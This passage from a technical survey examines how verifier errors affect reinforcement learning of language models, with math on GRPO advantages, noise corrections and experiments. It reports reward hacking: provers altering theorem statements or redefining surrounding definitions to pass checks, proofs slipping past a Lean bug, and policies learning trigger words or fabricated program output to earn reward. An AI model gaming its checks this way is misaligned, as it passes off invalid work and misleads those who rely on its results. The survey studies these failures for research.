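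Other translation errors make a problem easier. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. Some Lean versions leave out the second part, so proving the inequality alone earns full reward. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from a contradiction. An early version of one problem assumed that a repeating sequence had no period smaller than N but didn't exclude a period of 0, which every sequence has. A policy could therefore prove the theorem from the contradiction, without doing the intended mathematics.

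The audit covered about 10,000 problems across 13 versions of the five problem sets. Automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings about arithmetic such as subtraction or division by zero. For 398 findings, the checks either proved a statement faulty or identified an unsound axiom. Half of these were axioms in one set, ProverBench. An axiom needs no proof, so if a file declares the target theorem as an axiom, the policy can cite it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against treating these counts as error rates, because several versions contain the same problems.

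They also corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Correcting statements that were too easy lowered pass rates. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and its overall score may then hide them.

### Ways around the kernel

A training system also needs software that runs Lean and turns the result into a reward. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the command "apply?" could combine with another error and make Lean drop a theorem without sending it to the kernel or reporting a problem. Software that looked only for error messages then counted the proof as valid. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had passed this way.

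A policy can also change the statement it has to prove. In *GAR* (2025), a prover trained without a penalty for altering statements began to simplify them, and by the fourth step it had modified 74% of them at least once. With the penalty, the share stayed below 40%.

A policy that can edit the definitions around a theorem can change the theorem's meaning even if its text is fixed, for example by redefining "prime" to include every number. Meituan's developers encountered this kind of weakness while training a 560-billion-parameter prover (*LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Their system checked that the code was valid and the target theorem unchanged, but let the policy edit everything else in the file. Around step 80, the pass rate rose sharply.

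At step 100, 97.6% of 1,024 sampled proofs passed the original checks, but only 27.9% also passed a new check for forbidden changes elsewhere in the file. The developers went back to step 80 and resumed training with the new check in the reward. By step 96, 48.7% of proofs passed all the checks. Another 20% or so passed the original checks but failed the new one, so the policy was still producing invalid proofs.

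## What random verifier errors do to training

Meituan's prover learned to trigger the errors that earned it a reward. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors, because the chance of one depends only on whether the response is correct. A verifier with random errors behaves as if it judged every response perfectly and then sometimes reversed the verdict at random. Real errors are rarely this simple, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* found that systematic ones can do more damage than their average rate suggests. But random errors are easy to analyze mathematically and to add to an experiment.

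### How J scales the advantage

Let FPR be the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate. The verifier accepts a correct response with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR. Youden's index is the difference:

J = 1 − FNR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are independent of correctness. It is negative if the verifier accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones.

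If the policy answers correctly with probability q, the pass rate is

p = q(1 − FNR) + (1 − q)FPR = FPR + Jq

In a large group, the rewards have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so the average advantages are

for a correct response, (1 − FNR − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = (1 − q)J / √(p(1 − p))

for a wrong response, (FPR − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = −qJ / √(p(1 − p))

In GRPO, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses is J / √(p(1 − p)), where J is the difference in their acceptance rates and p is the fraction of all responses the verifier accepts. False positives raise the group's mean reward, but subtracting the mean removes the part that correct and wrong responses share, which leaves J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), so two verifiers with the same J can still produce different gaps. Wen and colleagues' result for sound and unsound reasoning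 has the same form.

### An equation for wrong responses

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to predict how a policy changes during training. Let w = 1 − q be the probability of a wrong response to one problem. In their simplest version, the policy only chooses between a correct and a wrong response, and a single number z sets the odds, with w = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The policy gradient changes z in proportion to the advantage gap times w(1 − w). Changing z then changes w by another factor of w(1 − w), which gives

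dw/dt = −η · J / √(p(1 − p)) · w²(1 − w)²

where t is training time and η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive when w is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is above 0, w falls toward 0 and the policy learns.
- If J is 0, w has no tendency to rise or fall, although chance differences between samples can still move it.
- If J is below 0, w rises toward 1 and training destroys the policy's ability to solve the problem.

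Rad and colleagues extend the equation to several kinds of correct and wrong solutions, and the direction of training still depends only on the sign of J. When J is positive, the policy concentrates on whichever correct solution it favored at the start, which resembles the narrowing that Zhou and Li measured on Countdown. The remaining wrong responses spread evenly over the kinds of mistake, which slows their decline.

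### "Rate, not fate"

According to the equation, training with any verifier that has a positive J eventually reaches the same result as training with a perfect one. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors change the speed of learning but not the final result.

The paper gives the ratio of the noisy speed to the perfect speed as proportional to 1/J, which would mean that a worse verifier makes training faster. This must be a slip. Dividing the equation for a noisy verifier by the one for a perfect verifier gives

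noisy speed / perfect speed = J · √(w(1 − w)) / √(p(1 − p))

Training speed therefore scales with J, and the time needed scales with 1/J. In the paper's example, training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

Even that example holds only for problems of medium difficulty. Suppose both error rates are 25%, so J is 0.5. If the policy is right half the time, learning is half as fast as with a perfect verifier. If it is right 99% or 1% of the time, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.44 instead of 0.10, and learning is about 11% as fast.

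False negatives also change how the last errors disappear. When nearly every response is correct and the verifier never rejects a correct one, failures are rare and the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives each wrong response a large penalty. As w approaches 0, the standard deviation is about √(Jw), and

dw/dt ≈ −η√J · w^(3/2), so w ≈ 4 / (η²Jt²)

If the verifier rejects some correct responses, failures never become rare. The standard deviation approaches the constant √(FNR(1 − FNR)), and

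dw/dt ≈ −ηJw² / √(FNR(1 − FNR)), so w ≈ √(FNR(1 − FNR)) / (ηJt)

With any false-negative rate above zero, error eventually shrinks as 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is training time. Cutting the remaining error to a tenth then takes about ten times as long, compared with about three times as long without false negatives. By the full equation, if a training budget takes a policy from 50% wrong to 1% wrong with a perfect verifier, the same budget leaves it about 2.5% wrong with a verifier that rejects 10% of correct responses.

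A KL penalty changes the final result even with unlimited training, because w settles where the penalty's pull toward the reference model balances the push from the rewards. A smaller J weakens that push, so the policy settles closer to the reference. Suppose the reference model solves a problem half the time and the penalty's weight is 0.05 times η. In Rad and colleagues' equation for this case (with their factor for the variety of solutions set to 1), w settles at about 3% with a perfect verifier and about 11% when both error rates are 25%.

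### When most rewarded responses are wrong

Random errors are most troubling on hard problems. When only 1% of responses are correct, as in the earlier example of 1,000 responses, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and 2% of wrong ones gives about 69% of its rewards to wrong responses. This happens even though its J is 0.88, close to the perfect score of 1.

The expected update still favors correct answers, because GRPO also lowers the probability of responses the verifier rejects. The pass rate is 2.88%, so in a large group each pass gets an advantage of +5.81 and each fail gets −0.17. Since 90% of correct responses pass, their average advantage is about +5.2. Only 2% of wrong responses pass, and the penalties on the other 98% outweigh those rewards, so wrong responses average −0.05. This relies on the errors being random. If the verifier always accepted a particular wrong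 answer, each response with that answer would get +5.81.

Wrong responses have an expected advantage of −0.05, which is tiny compared with the standard deviation of about 0.84. One would have to average about 250 of them before the random error in the average shrank to the size of the expected value.

A group of eight is far too small for that. About 21% of such groups contain at least one pass, but only 7% contain a correct response that passed. So in two thirds of the groups that produce any update, every rewarded response is wrong. A lone wrong pass gets an advantage of +2.65, and if a correct response in the same group was rejected, it gets −0.38. Dynamic sampling, which discards groups with identical rewards, would keep all of these misleading groups. Larger groups help, but Rad and colleagues show that random fluctuations in the update shrink only with the square root of the group size,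 so halving them takes four times as many rollouts.

### Random errors in code training

Rad and colleagues tested their equation by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program the model wrote on the problem's tests, then reversed some of the verdicts at random. They trained for 1,410 steps using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. The table shows pass@1 on 594 new problems, averaged over five runs per setting. Pass@1 was about 12.8% before training.

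| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As predicted, the policy improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was 0 and got worse when J was negative. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe, given that J = 0.3 brought gains of only two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses grew longer as the policy got worse. Responses that hit the length limit automatically got a reward of 0, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

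The noisy runs were still behind the clean ones when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where the accuracy curves would have ended. The experiment therefore doesn't show that noisy and clean training reach the same final accuracy.

### Flipped rewards in math

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported a much higher tolerance for errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems using PPO, with four rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. For a randomly chosen share of the problems, they reversed the rewards of all four rollouts, so correct answers got 0 and wrong ones got 1.

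With no flips, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of problems flipped, it reached 72.02%, even though J was only 0.2. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed.

Much of the rise from 5% to above 70% didn't require any information about correctness. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded stock phrases such as "We know that" and "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. They conclude that the model had already learned to reason before this training and only needed encouragement to do so. If so, the experiment is a weak test of how well a policy can learn something new from unreliable verdicts.

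The result also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-3B still learned with 40% of verdicts flipped, though more slowly, while Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 with 30% flipped. The equation predicts only slower learning for the Llama run, where J was 0.4. Random flips also don't represent errors from faulty answer keys, which produce the same wrong verdict every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of such errors.

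### Errors that affect a whole group

Lv and colleagues flipped whole problems because they thought flipping individual responses would only slow training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared the two in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and found signs of the opposite. They used GRPO with groups of 16 on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a penalty for responses without a code block.

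They flipped 10% of test results in four ways. The table shows the average share of tests passed on 90 new problems at the end of training, after subtracting any penalties.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results across the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| One response's results on all tests | 0.863 | 0.835 |
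| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping whole groups did the least damage, although most of the other settings had only one or two runs. The four methods have the same error rates, so J can't explain the difference.

The advantages offer an explanation. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens to a share f of groups, the average advantage is the original one times

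(1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f

When f is 10%, training keeps 80% of the expected signal. If all the verdicts in a group flip together, a group of all fails becomes a group of all passes, and the advantages are zero in both cases. Independent flips can produce nonzero advantages even when every response is wrong. If all 16 responses fail every test and the verifier flips each verdict independently with 10% probability, the group will contain both passes and fails 81% of the time. If only one response falsely passes, its advantage is +3.87. On average these updates favor no particular wrong response, but they make training noisier.

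Plesner and colleagues also varied the share of flipped groups, using three to six runs per setting with Qwen3 8B. The table gives the change in the average share of tests passed late in training, compared with clean training.

| Groups flipped | Change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

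The losses at error rates up to 20% are small, but the intervals include losses of almost three points, so Plesner and colleagues don't claim that any particular error rate is safe. In a smaller set of runs, the best pass@1 fell from 81.4% with clean rewards to 75.6% with 40% of rewards flipped. The best pass@16 was 89.4% in both cases, so the policy could still find the solutions but produced them less often.

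Two features of the setup probably made the noise easier to tolerate. The system chose anew which verdicts to flip each time a problem came up, so a problem judged wrongly once could be judged correctly the next time. It also never flipped the penalty for a missing code block, so the model could always learn the required format. Some of the improvement under heavy noise may come from learning that format.

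### More rollouts as a remedy

If errors only slow learning, more computation should make up for them. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO with group sizes of 8, 16 and 32. For each group size, they tried every combination of false-positive and false-negative rates from 0% to 50% in steps of ten points, for a total of 108 runs per model.

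More rollouts improved accuracy but didn't close the gap between noisy and clean training. Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted a curve to the larger model's results, in which each doubling of the group size adds about 3.4 points. Raising both error rates from 0% to 40% subtracts about 18 points. Offsetting that loss would take about five doublings, if the gains continued at that rate.

Additional tests with equal error rates used groups of 4 to 64 rollouts. The larger model did better with 30% errors and groups of 64 than with a perfect verifier and groups of 4. More rollouts can therefore compensate for verifier errors, but this comparison used 16 times as many. A perfect verifier would also benefit from more rollouts, so it may still do better when both use the same number.

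These results don't refute the "rate, not fate" claim, which concerns unlimited training without a KL penalty. Each run made one pass through the data and used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. Mitsuhashi and colleagues say the training reward leveled off well before the end, so more steps might not have helped. But the equation also predicts that noisy training with a KL penalty levels off at a lower accuracy.

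Other training choices matter too. According to Gupta and Joshi, random flips of individual rewards cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which used a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. (The paper's main proposal is to correct the update using known error rates.)

### Which kind of error costs more

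Studies disagree about whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, a verifier with a J of 0.3 gave worse results when all its errors were false positives (14.6%) than when they were all false negatives (16.0%). Gupta and Joshi treat this as a general finding. Mitsuhashi and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that false negatives do more harm and that a moderate rate of false positives may help.

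Their fitted curves don't support that conclusion well. For the larger model, the curve predicts that 30% false positives alone would raise accuracy by 8.5 points over a perfect verifier, and 30% false negatives alone by 7.8. Gains this large from random errors are implausible and may result from fitting a simple curve to a single run per setting. For the smaller model, the curve predicts that false positives would lower accuracy by 6.1 points and false negatives by 2.1, which is the reverse of the stated conclusion.

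Plesner and colleagues also varied the rates of the two errors separately, but their method couldn't distinguish their effects. For each group, the system made one random decision about whether to fail all correct results and another about whether to pass all wrong ones. If only one happened, every response got the same reward and the group had no effect on training. If both happened, every advantage was reversed. With rates of 30% and 5%, the training signal is unchanged in 66.5% of groups, absent in 32% and reversed in 1.5%, regardless of which error has which rate.

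Rad and colleagues' equation suggests that the effect of random verifier errors depends on how often the policy is right. The table shows the training time the equation predicts, as a multiple of the time with a perfect verifier. J is 0.9 in every case.

| Improvement in the share correct | 10% false positives | 10% false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 50% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| From 50% to 99% | 1.1 | 2.1 |

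When most responses are wrong, false positives add many undeserved passes to the few real ones. This raises the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks the advantage of a correct response. When most responses are correct, false negatives have the same effect by adding undeserved fails.

This would explain Rad and colleagues' result, since their model solved only 13% to 21% of problems. They instead connect it to the late decay of error, but error decays more slowly with false negatives, which would predict a worse result for the run that had them, and that run did better. The advantage gap ranks the two runs correctly. At a success rate of 12.8%, it is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight the difference is smaller, about 0.75 versus 0.60, because a verifier that rejects 70% of correct responses leaves many groups with no passes.

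The curves from Mitsuhashi and colleagues loosely fit this explanation. False positives hurt the smaller model more than false negatives did; its predicted accuracy with a perfect verifier was 40% to 53%. The two kinds of error hurt the larger model about equally, and its predicted accuracy was 61% to 68%. Neither study sorted problems by success rate while holding J fixed, which would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, reducing false positives matters most on problems the policy rarely solves, and reducing false negatives matters more as its success rate rises.

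## Correcting the update for known error rates

Random verifier errors weaken the training signal by a predictable amount, so anyone who knows the error rates can try to correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. The backward correction adjusts the reward, and the forward correction changes how much passes and fails count in the policy gradient.

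### The backward correction

The average observed reward is the acceptance rate, which is FPR + J for a correct response and FPR for a wrong one. Subtracting FPR leaves J and 0, and dividing by J gives 1 and 0, which are the rewards a perfect verifier would give. For an observed reward r, the corrected reward is therefore

r̂ = (r − FPR) / J

Suppose the false-positive rate is 10% and the false-negative rate is 30%, so J is 0.6. A pass then counts 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and a fail counts −0.1/0.6 = −0.17. The averages are

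for a correct response, 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1

for a wrong response, 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0

The correction works only on average. A correct response that the verifier rejects still gets −0.17, and a wrong one that it accepts gets 1.5. The variance of the corrected reward is FNR(1 − FNR)/J² for correct responses and FPR(1 − FPR)/J² for wrong ones, so it grows quickly as J shrinks. In the example, the standard deviation for a correct response is 0.76. With an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 50%, J is 0.1, the corrected reward is 6 for a pass and −4 for a fail, and the standard deviation for a correct response is 5. Estimating the average reward for correct responses to within about 0.1 would take 58 of them in the first case and 2,500 in the second.

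Dividing by J magnifies the useful difference and the noise equally, so the corrected rewards contain no more information than the original ones about which responses are correct.

### Why GRPO cancels it

Subtracting the group's mean cancels any constant subtracted from all the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any positive factor that multiplies them all. The table shows this for a group of eight answers, two of which passed, using the same error rates of 10% and 30%.

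| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1 | 0 |
| Corrected reward | 1.50 | −0.17 |
| Observed reward minus group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Corrected reward minus group mean | 1.25 | −0.42 |
| GRPO advantage, with or without correction | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. The correction then multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 1.67 here, which has the same effect as a larger learning rate. That effect mostly disappears with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, because Adam divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients.

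A KL penalty makes the correction more useful. The factor 1/J scales up the rewards but not the penalty, so the policy can move further from the reference model. Multiplying the penalty's weight by J and dividing the learning rate by J gives the same update without correcting any rewards.

### The forward correction and appeals

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. One pair of weights that achieves this is FNR for a pass and FNR − 1 for a fail. With the rates above, a pass counts +0.3 and a fail −0.7, and the averages are

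for a correct response, 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

for a wrong response, 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6

In general, correct responses get an average reward of 0 and wrong ones get −J. The update lowers the probability of wrong responses, which raises the probability of correct ones. On average, it points in the same direction as the update from a perfect verifier and is J times as long. The correction doesn't divide by J, so a small J can't produce huge rewards.

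These weights are the observed reward minus the constant 1 − FNR. Subtracting any other constant would give the same average direction, so a wrong estimate of the false-negative rate changes only how noisy the update is. If GRPO subtracts the group's mean afterwards, the constant cancels.

Cai and colleagues report that both corrections beat uncorrected training on math, and that models trained with the forward correction learned faster and more stably under heavy noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, uncorrected noise cut the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%. Some of the noise in these experiments depended on the format of the answer, so random errors may not explain the whole loss.

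The same survey gives the error rates that Cai and colleagues measured for two real verifiers on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The backward correction would barely change its rewards, from 1 and 0 to 1.12 and 0. A language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so J was about 0.5 and the corrected rewards would be 1.32 and −0.67.

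To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck answers that the rule-based checker rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 responses, all of them correct, and the language model overturns 15 of 100 sampled rejections. At that rate, an estimated 60 of the 400 rejections are mistakes, and the false-negative rate is about 60/660, or 9%. TinyV instead changes the reward of each response whose rejection it overturns, so it uses information about individual responses that an overall rate doesn't contain.

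The estimate depends on the accuracy of the model that rechecks rejected answers. If that model recognized all 60 correct answers but accepted wrong ones as often as the language-model verifier above, it would also overturn about 114 of the other 340 rejections. It would then overturn about 174 rejections instead of 60, and the estimated false-negative rate would be about 22%.

### Noise-corrected GRPO

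*Noise-corrected GRPO* uses the same backward correction, which it takes from a 2013 method for learning from mislabeled data, and changes the normalization so that the correction survives. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Set aside 20% of the problems, with their correct answers, and spoil half of the answers by changing numbers or adding bugs to code.
2. Run the verifier on these answers and count its false positives and false negatives.
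3. Train on the other problems. For each group, compute the corrected rewards and subtract their mean.
4. Either use the results as advantages, as in Dr. GRPO, or divide them by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect verifier's rewards would have.

The estimate in the last step is √Z, where

Z = var(r̂) − [m · FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − m) · FPR(1 − FPR)] / J²

and m is the group's mean corrected reward. The formula starts from the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracts the part that verifier errors are expected to add.

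The correction can go wrong in small groups. With the error rates of 10% and 30%, if two out of eight responses pass, each pass gets an advantage of +2.44 instead of +1.73, but a lone pass gets +5.05 instead of +2.65. If all eight responses are wrong, there is a 38% chance that exactly one passes, so the correction nearly doubles the weight of many false positives. With six passes, Z is slightly negative, so the algorithm replaces it with a small positive constant, which then determines the size of the advantages. A constant of 0.01 would give each pass +4.2 and each fail −12.5.

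The main experiments avoid this problem by using the Dr. GRPO version, with a KL penalty. The researchers first trained a small Qwen model and a small Llama model on GSM8K while randomly flipping correct rewards at known rates. Without flips, accuracy was 74.3% for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

| False-positive / false-negative rate | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
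|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 15% | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 10% / 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20% / 30% | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30% / 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 40% / 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction raised scores in every reported setting, but they stayed well below the clean-reward scores when J was small. On the harder MATH problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 52.2% with clean rewards. When the verifier's two error rates were 30% and 40%, the model scored 24.9% without the correction and 31.6% with it.

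In three rows, the corrected Llama model did better than the one trained on clean rewards. The paper suggests that the correction acts as regularization and so helps the model generalize. But the correction at best reproduces the clean update on average, so the extra gain must come from the remaining noise, from chance or from poorly chosen settings in the clean run.

The researchers then used neural reward models as verifiers. They converted the models' scores to pass or fail and estimated the models' error rates with the first two steps of the algorithm. The first two rows of the table show accuracy on GSM8K, and the third shows accuracy on APPS, a set of programming problems.

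| Verifier | False-positive / false-negative rate | Qwen3-0.6B, before and after correction | Llama-3.2-1B, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% / 32.4% | 72.6%, 74.9% | 64.0%, 68.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% / 39.2% | 70.9%, 73.2% | 52.5%, 59.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 53% / 23.3% | 9.0%, 10.5% | 8.6%, 8.7% |

A further test with ordinary GRPO suggests how much these scores vary by chance. It compared uncorrected training, training with the backward correction but the usual normalization, and training with √Z. The first two should be identical because, as the paper explains, normalization cancels the correction. Yet with the Llama reward model they scored 76.5% and 72.8%. This is better evidence that two equivalent runs can differ by 3.7 points than that the correction needs √Z to work, which is what the paper takes it to prove. The √Z version scored 79.1%,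 only 2.6 points above uncorrected training.

All 22 comparisons using the Dr. GRPO version favored the correction, so chance is a less likely explanation for the results as a whole, and the correction probably did help in this setup. But every problem got the same factor of 1/J, so lowering the penalty weight and raising the learning rate should bring the same gains. The main runs also didn't use clipping, which may have made the uncorrected scores worse.

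### Are the rates known?

For GSM8K, the calibration set contained 747 correct and 747 spoiled answers. The paper's formula guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the estimate of J is within 0.108 of the true value. For the Llama reward model, whose J is 0.46, that is an error of up to 23.5%. This is a worst-case bound, and the usual approximation for sampling error gives a smaller margin of about 0.045, or 10%. With a mean baseline, an error in J changes only the size of the update, so even a 23.5% error would do little harm.

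A calibration set that doesn't resemble the policy's responses could cause larger errors. A number changed at random may be easier to spot than a mistake the policy makes in a plausible solution. Error rates can also change with the model being judged. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no access to an answer key, and its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the responses became stronger. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Correcting with a single pair of error rates multiplies the rewards on hard and easy problems by the same factor, so hard problems still get a weaker signal.

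### Are the errors independent?

Both corrections assume that a verifier's errors depend only on whether the response is correct. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined whether errors cluster within groups. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 24,998 math problems eight times each, and four rule-based checkers graded the answers. The intraclass correlation of the errors was 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.56. In terms of what they reveal about the error rate, eight responses with this correlation are worth

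8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A partial run with a 7-billion-parameter model gave 0.66 overall, but that model also stored its weights at lower precision, so the difference may not come from its size.

Xin cautions that problem difficulty may explain part of the correlation, because a checker that errs often on hard problems and rarely on easy ones will produce clustered errors even if they are independent within each problem. A more basic concern is that the calculation used the checkers' verdicts and the answer keys but no separate labels showing which responses were correct, and the paper doesn't explain how it identified errors without them. If it counted every rejection as an error, the 0.53 would largely measure how often the model's eight attempts fail together. Switching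 between the four checkers reversed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups, which suggests the choice among them matters little for most updates.

Clustering alone wouldn't bias the backward correction, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not errors are independent. It would affect the noise, and the experiment by Plesner and colleagues suggests that errors shared by a whole group may do less damage than separate ones. The √Z version is more sensitive to clustering, since its formula subtracts the noise that independent errors would add.

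The corrections fail when errors depend on what the response contains. Suppose a checker accepts every correct fraction, rejects every correct decimal and never accepts a wrong answer. If 30% of correct responses use decimals, the false-negative rate is 30% and J is 0.7. The backward correction then gives correct fractions a reward of 1.43 and correct decimals a reward of 0. The average reward over correct responses is 1, as intended, but the gap between fractions and decimals has grown from 1 to 1.43.

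Loose test suites and wrong answer keys also cause errors of this kind. For wrong keys, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found that the forward correction gave no consistent gain, even when it used the true error rates.

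## Errors the model can learn to trigger

Correcting for known error rates works only if the rates stay roughly constant during training. Random errors meet this condition, but some systematic errors don't. Suppose a verifier accepts every wrong response that contains a certain phrase, and 2% of wrong responses contain it, so the false-positive rate is 2%. If training raises that share to 90%, the false-positive rate also rises to 90%, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

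GRPO can drive this rise. A recurring false positive rewards the same feature every time, while random false positives reward different mistakes at different times, so no single mistake gains much. Each undeserved pass makes the recurring feature more likely, so it appears in more groups and is rewarded more often. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Some recurring errors don't meet this test, such as the false positives from Zhang's loose test suites, which did not become more common during training.

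### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues added different errors to a perfect verifier and compared the results. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer, so they could track the true reward alongside the faulty one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps. Each step used 64 new problems, with four rollouts per problem.

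Some of the errors were random. Others depended on the response: the verifier rejected correct answers that used a displayed formula, accepted wrong answers close to the right one, or accepted anything that contained a chosen word. The table shows pass@1 on 500 new problems after training. Before training, pass@1 was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
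| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, 50% false positives | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, 50% false negatives | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects displayed formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In a delay, accuracy lags behind clean training but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then stops at a lower level. In a collapse, it falls. They class the effect of random errors as a delay, although OLMo, trained with 50% random false negatives, was still 13.5 points behind at the end of training.

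The plateaus occurred because the verifier came to pass almost every wrong answer. When it accepted answers close to the right one, the false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then passed, so most advantages were zero and learning stopped. Better arithmetic may explain little of the earlier gains, since the untrained Qwen model already scored 53.3% when the researchers made its sampling less random.

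The same pattern appeared with two other training algorithms, across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but it also depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did no harm. When the checker accepted near misses, the same model collapsed at most tolerances, but it plateaued at one part in 10,000, the tolerance in ModelScope's math checker.

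### Conditional advantage

To explain why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain t

Here A*(y) is the advantage y would get from a perfect verifier. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group, and negative if they tend to be worse.

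Suppose four of eight responses are correct, so a perfect verifier gives each correct one +1 and each wrong one −1. A word that appears in three correct responses and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5. If those counts are reversed, the conditional advantage is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5.

If the verifier accepts any response containing the first word, as well as all correct answers, five responses pass. Responses with the word get an average advantage of +0.77 and the others get −0.77, so the word becomes more common. If responses with the word remain 75% correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 75% as the word spreads to every response. Every response then passes, so learning stops and accuracy plateaus at 75%.

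If the verifier accepts the second word instead, seven responses pass, and those containing the word still have an average advantage of +0.38. Training therefore makes this word more common too, but only 25% of the responses containing it are correct, so accuracy falls. Once every response contains the word, accuracy does not recover, because wrong answers pass as well and training no longer favors correct ones.

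The model's actual outputs fit this account. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model put the word before an otherwise normal solution. When the trigger was "python", it wrote what looked like a program and then made up the output, because it could not run code. In one example, the correct answer was 79.637 and the model gave −33.054.

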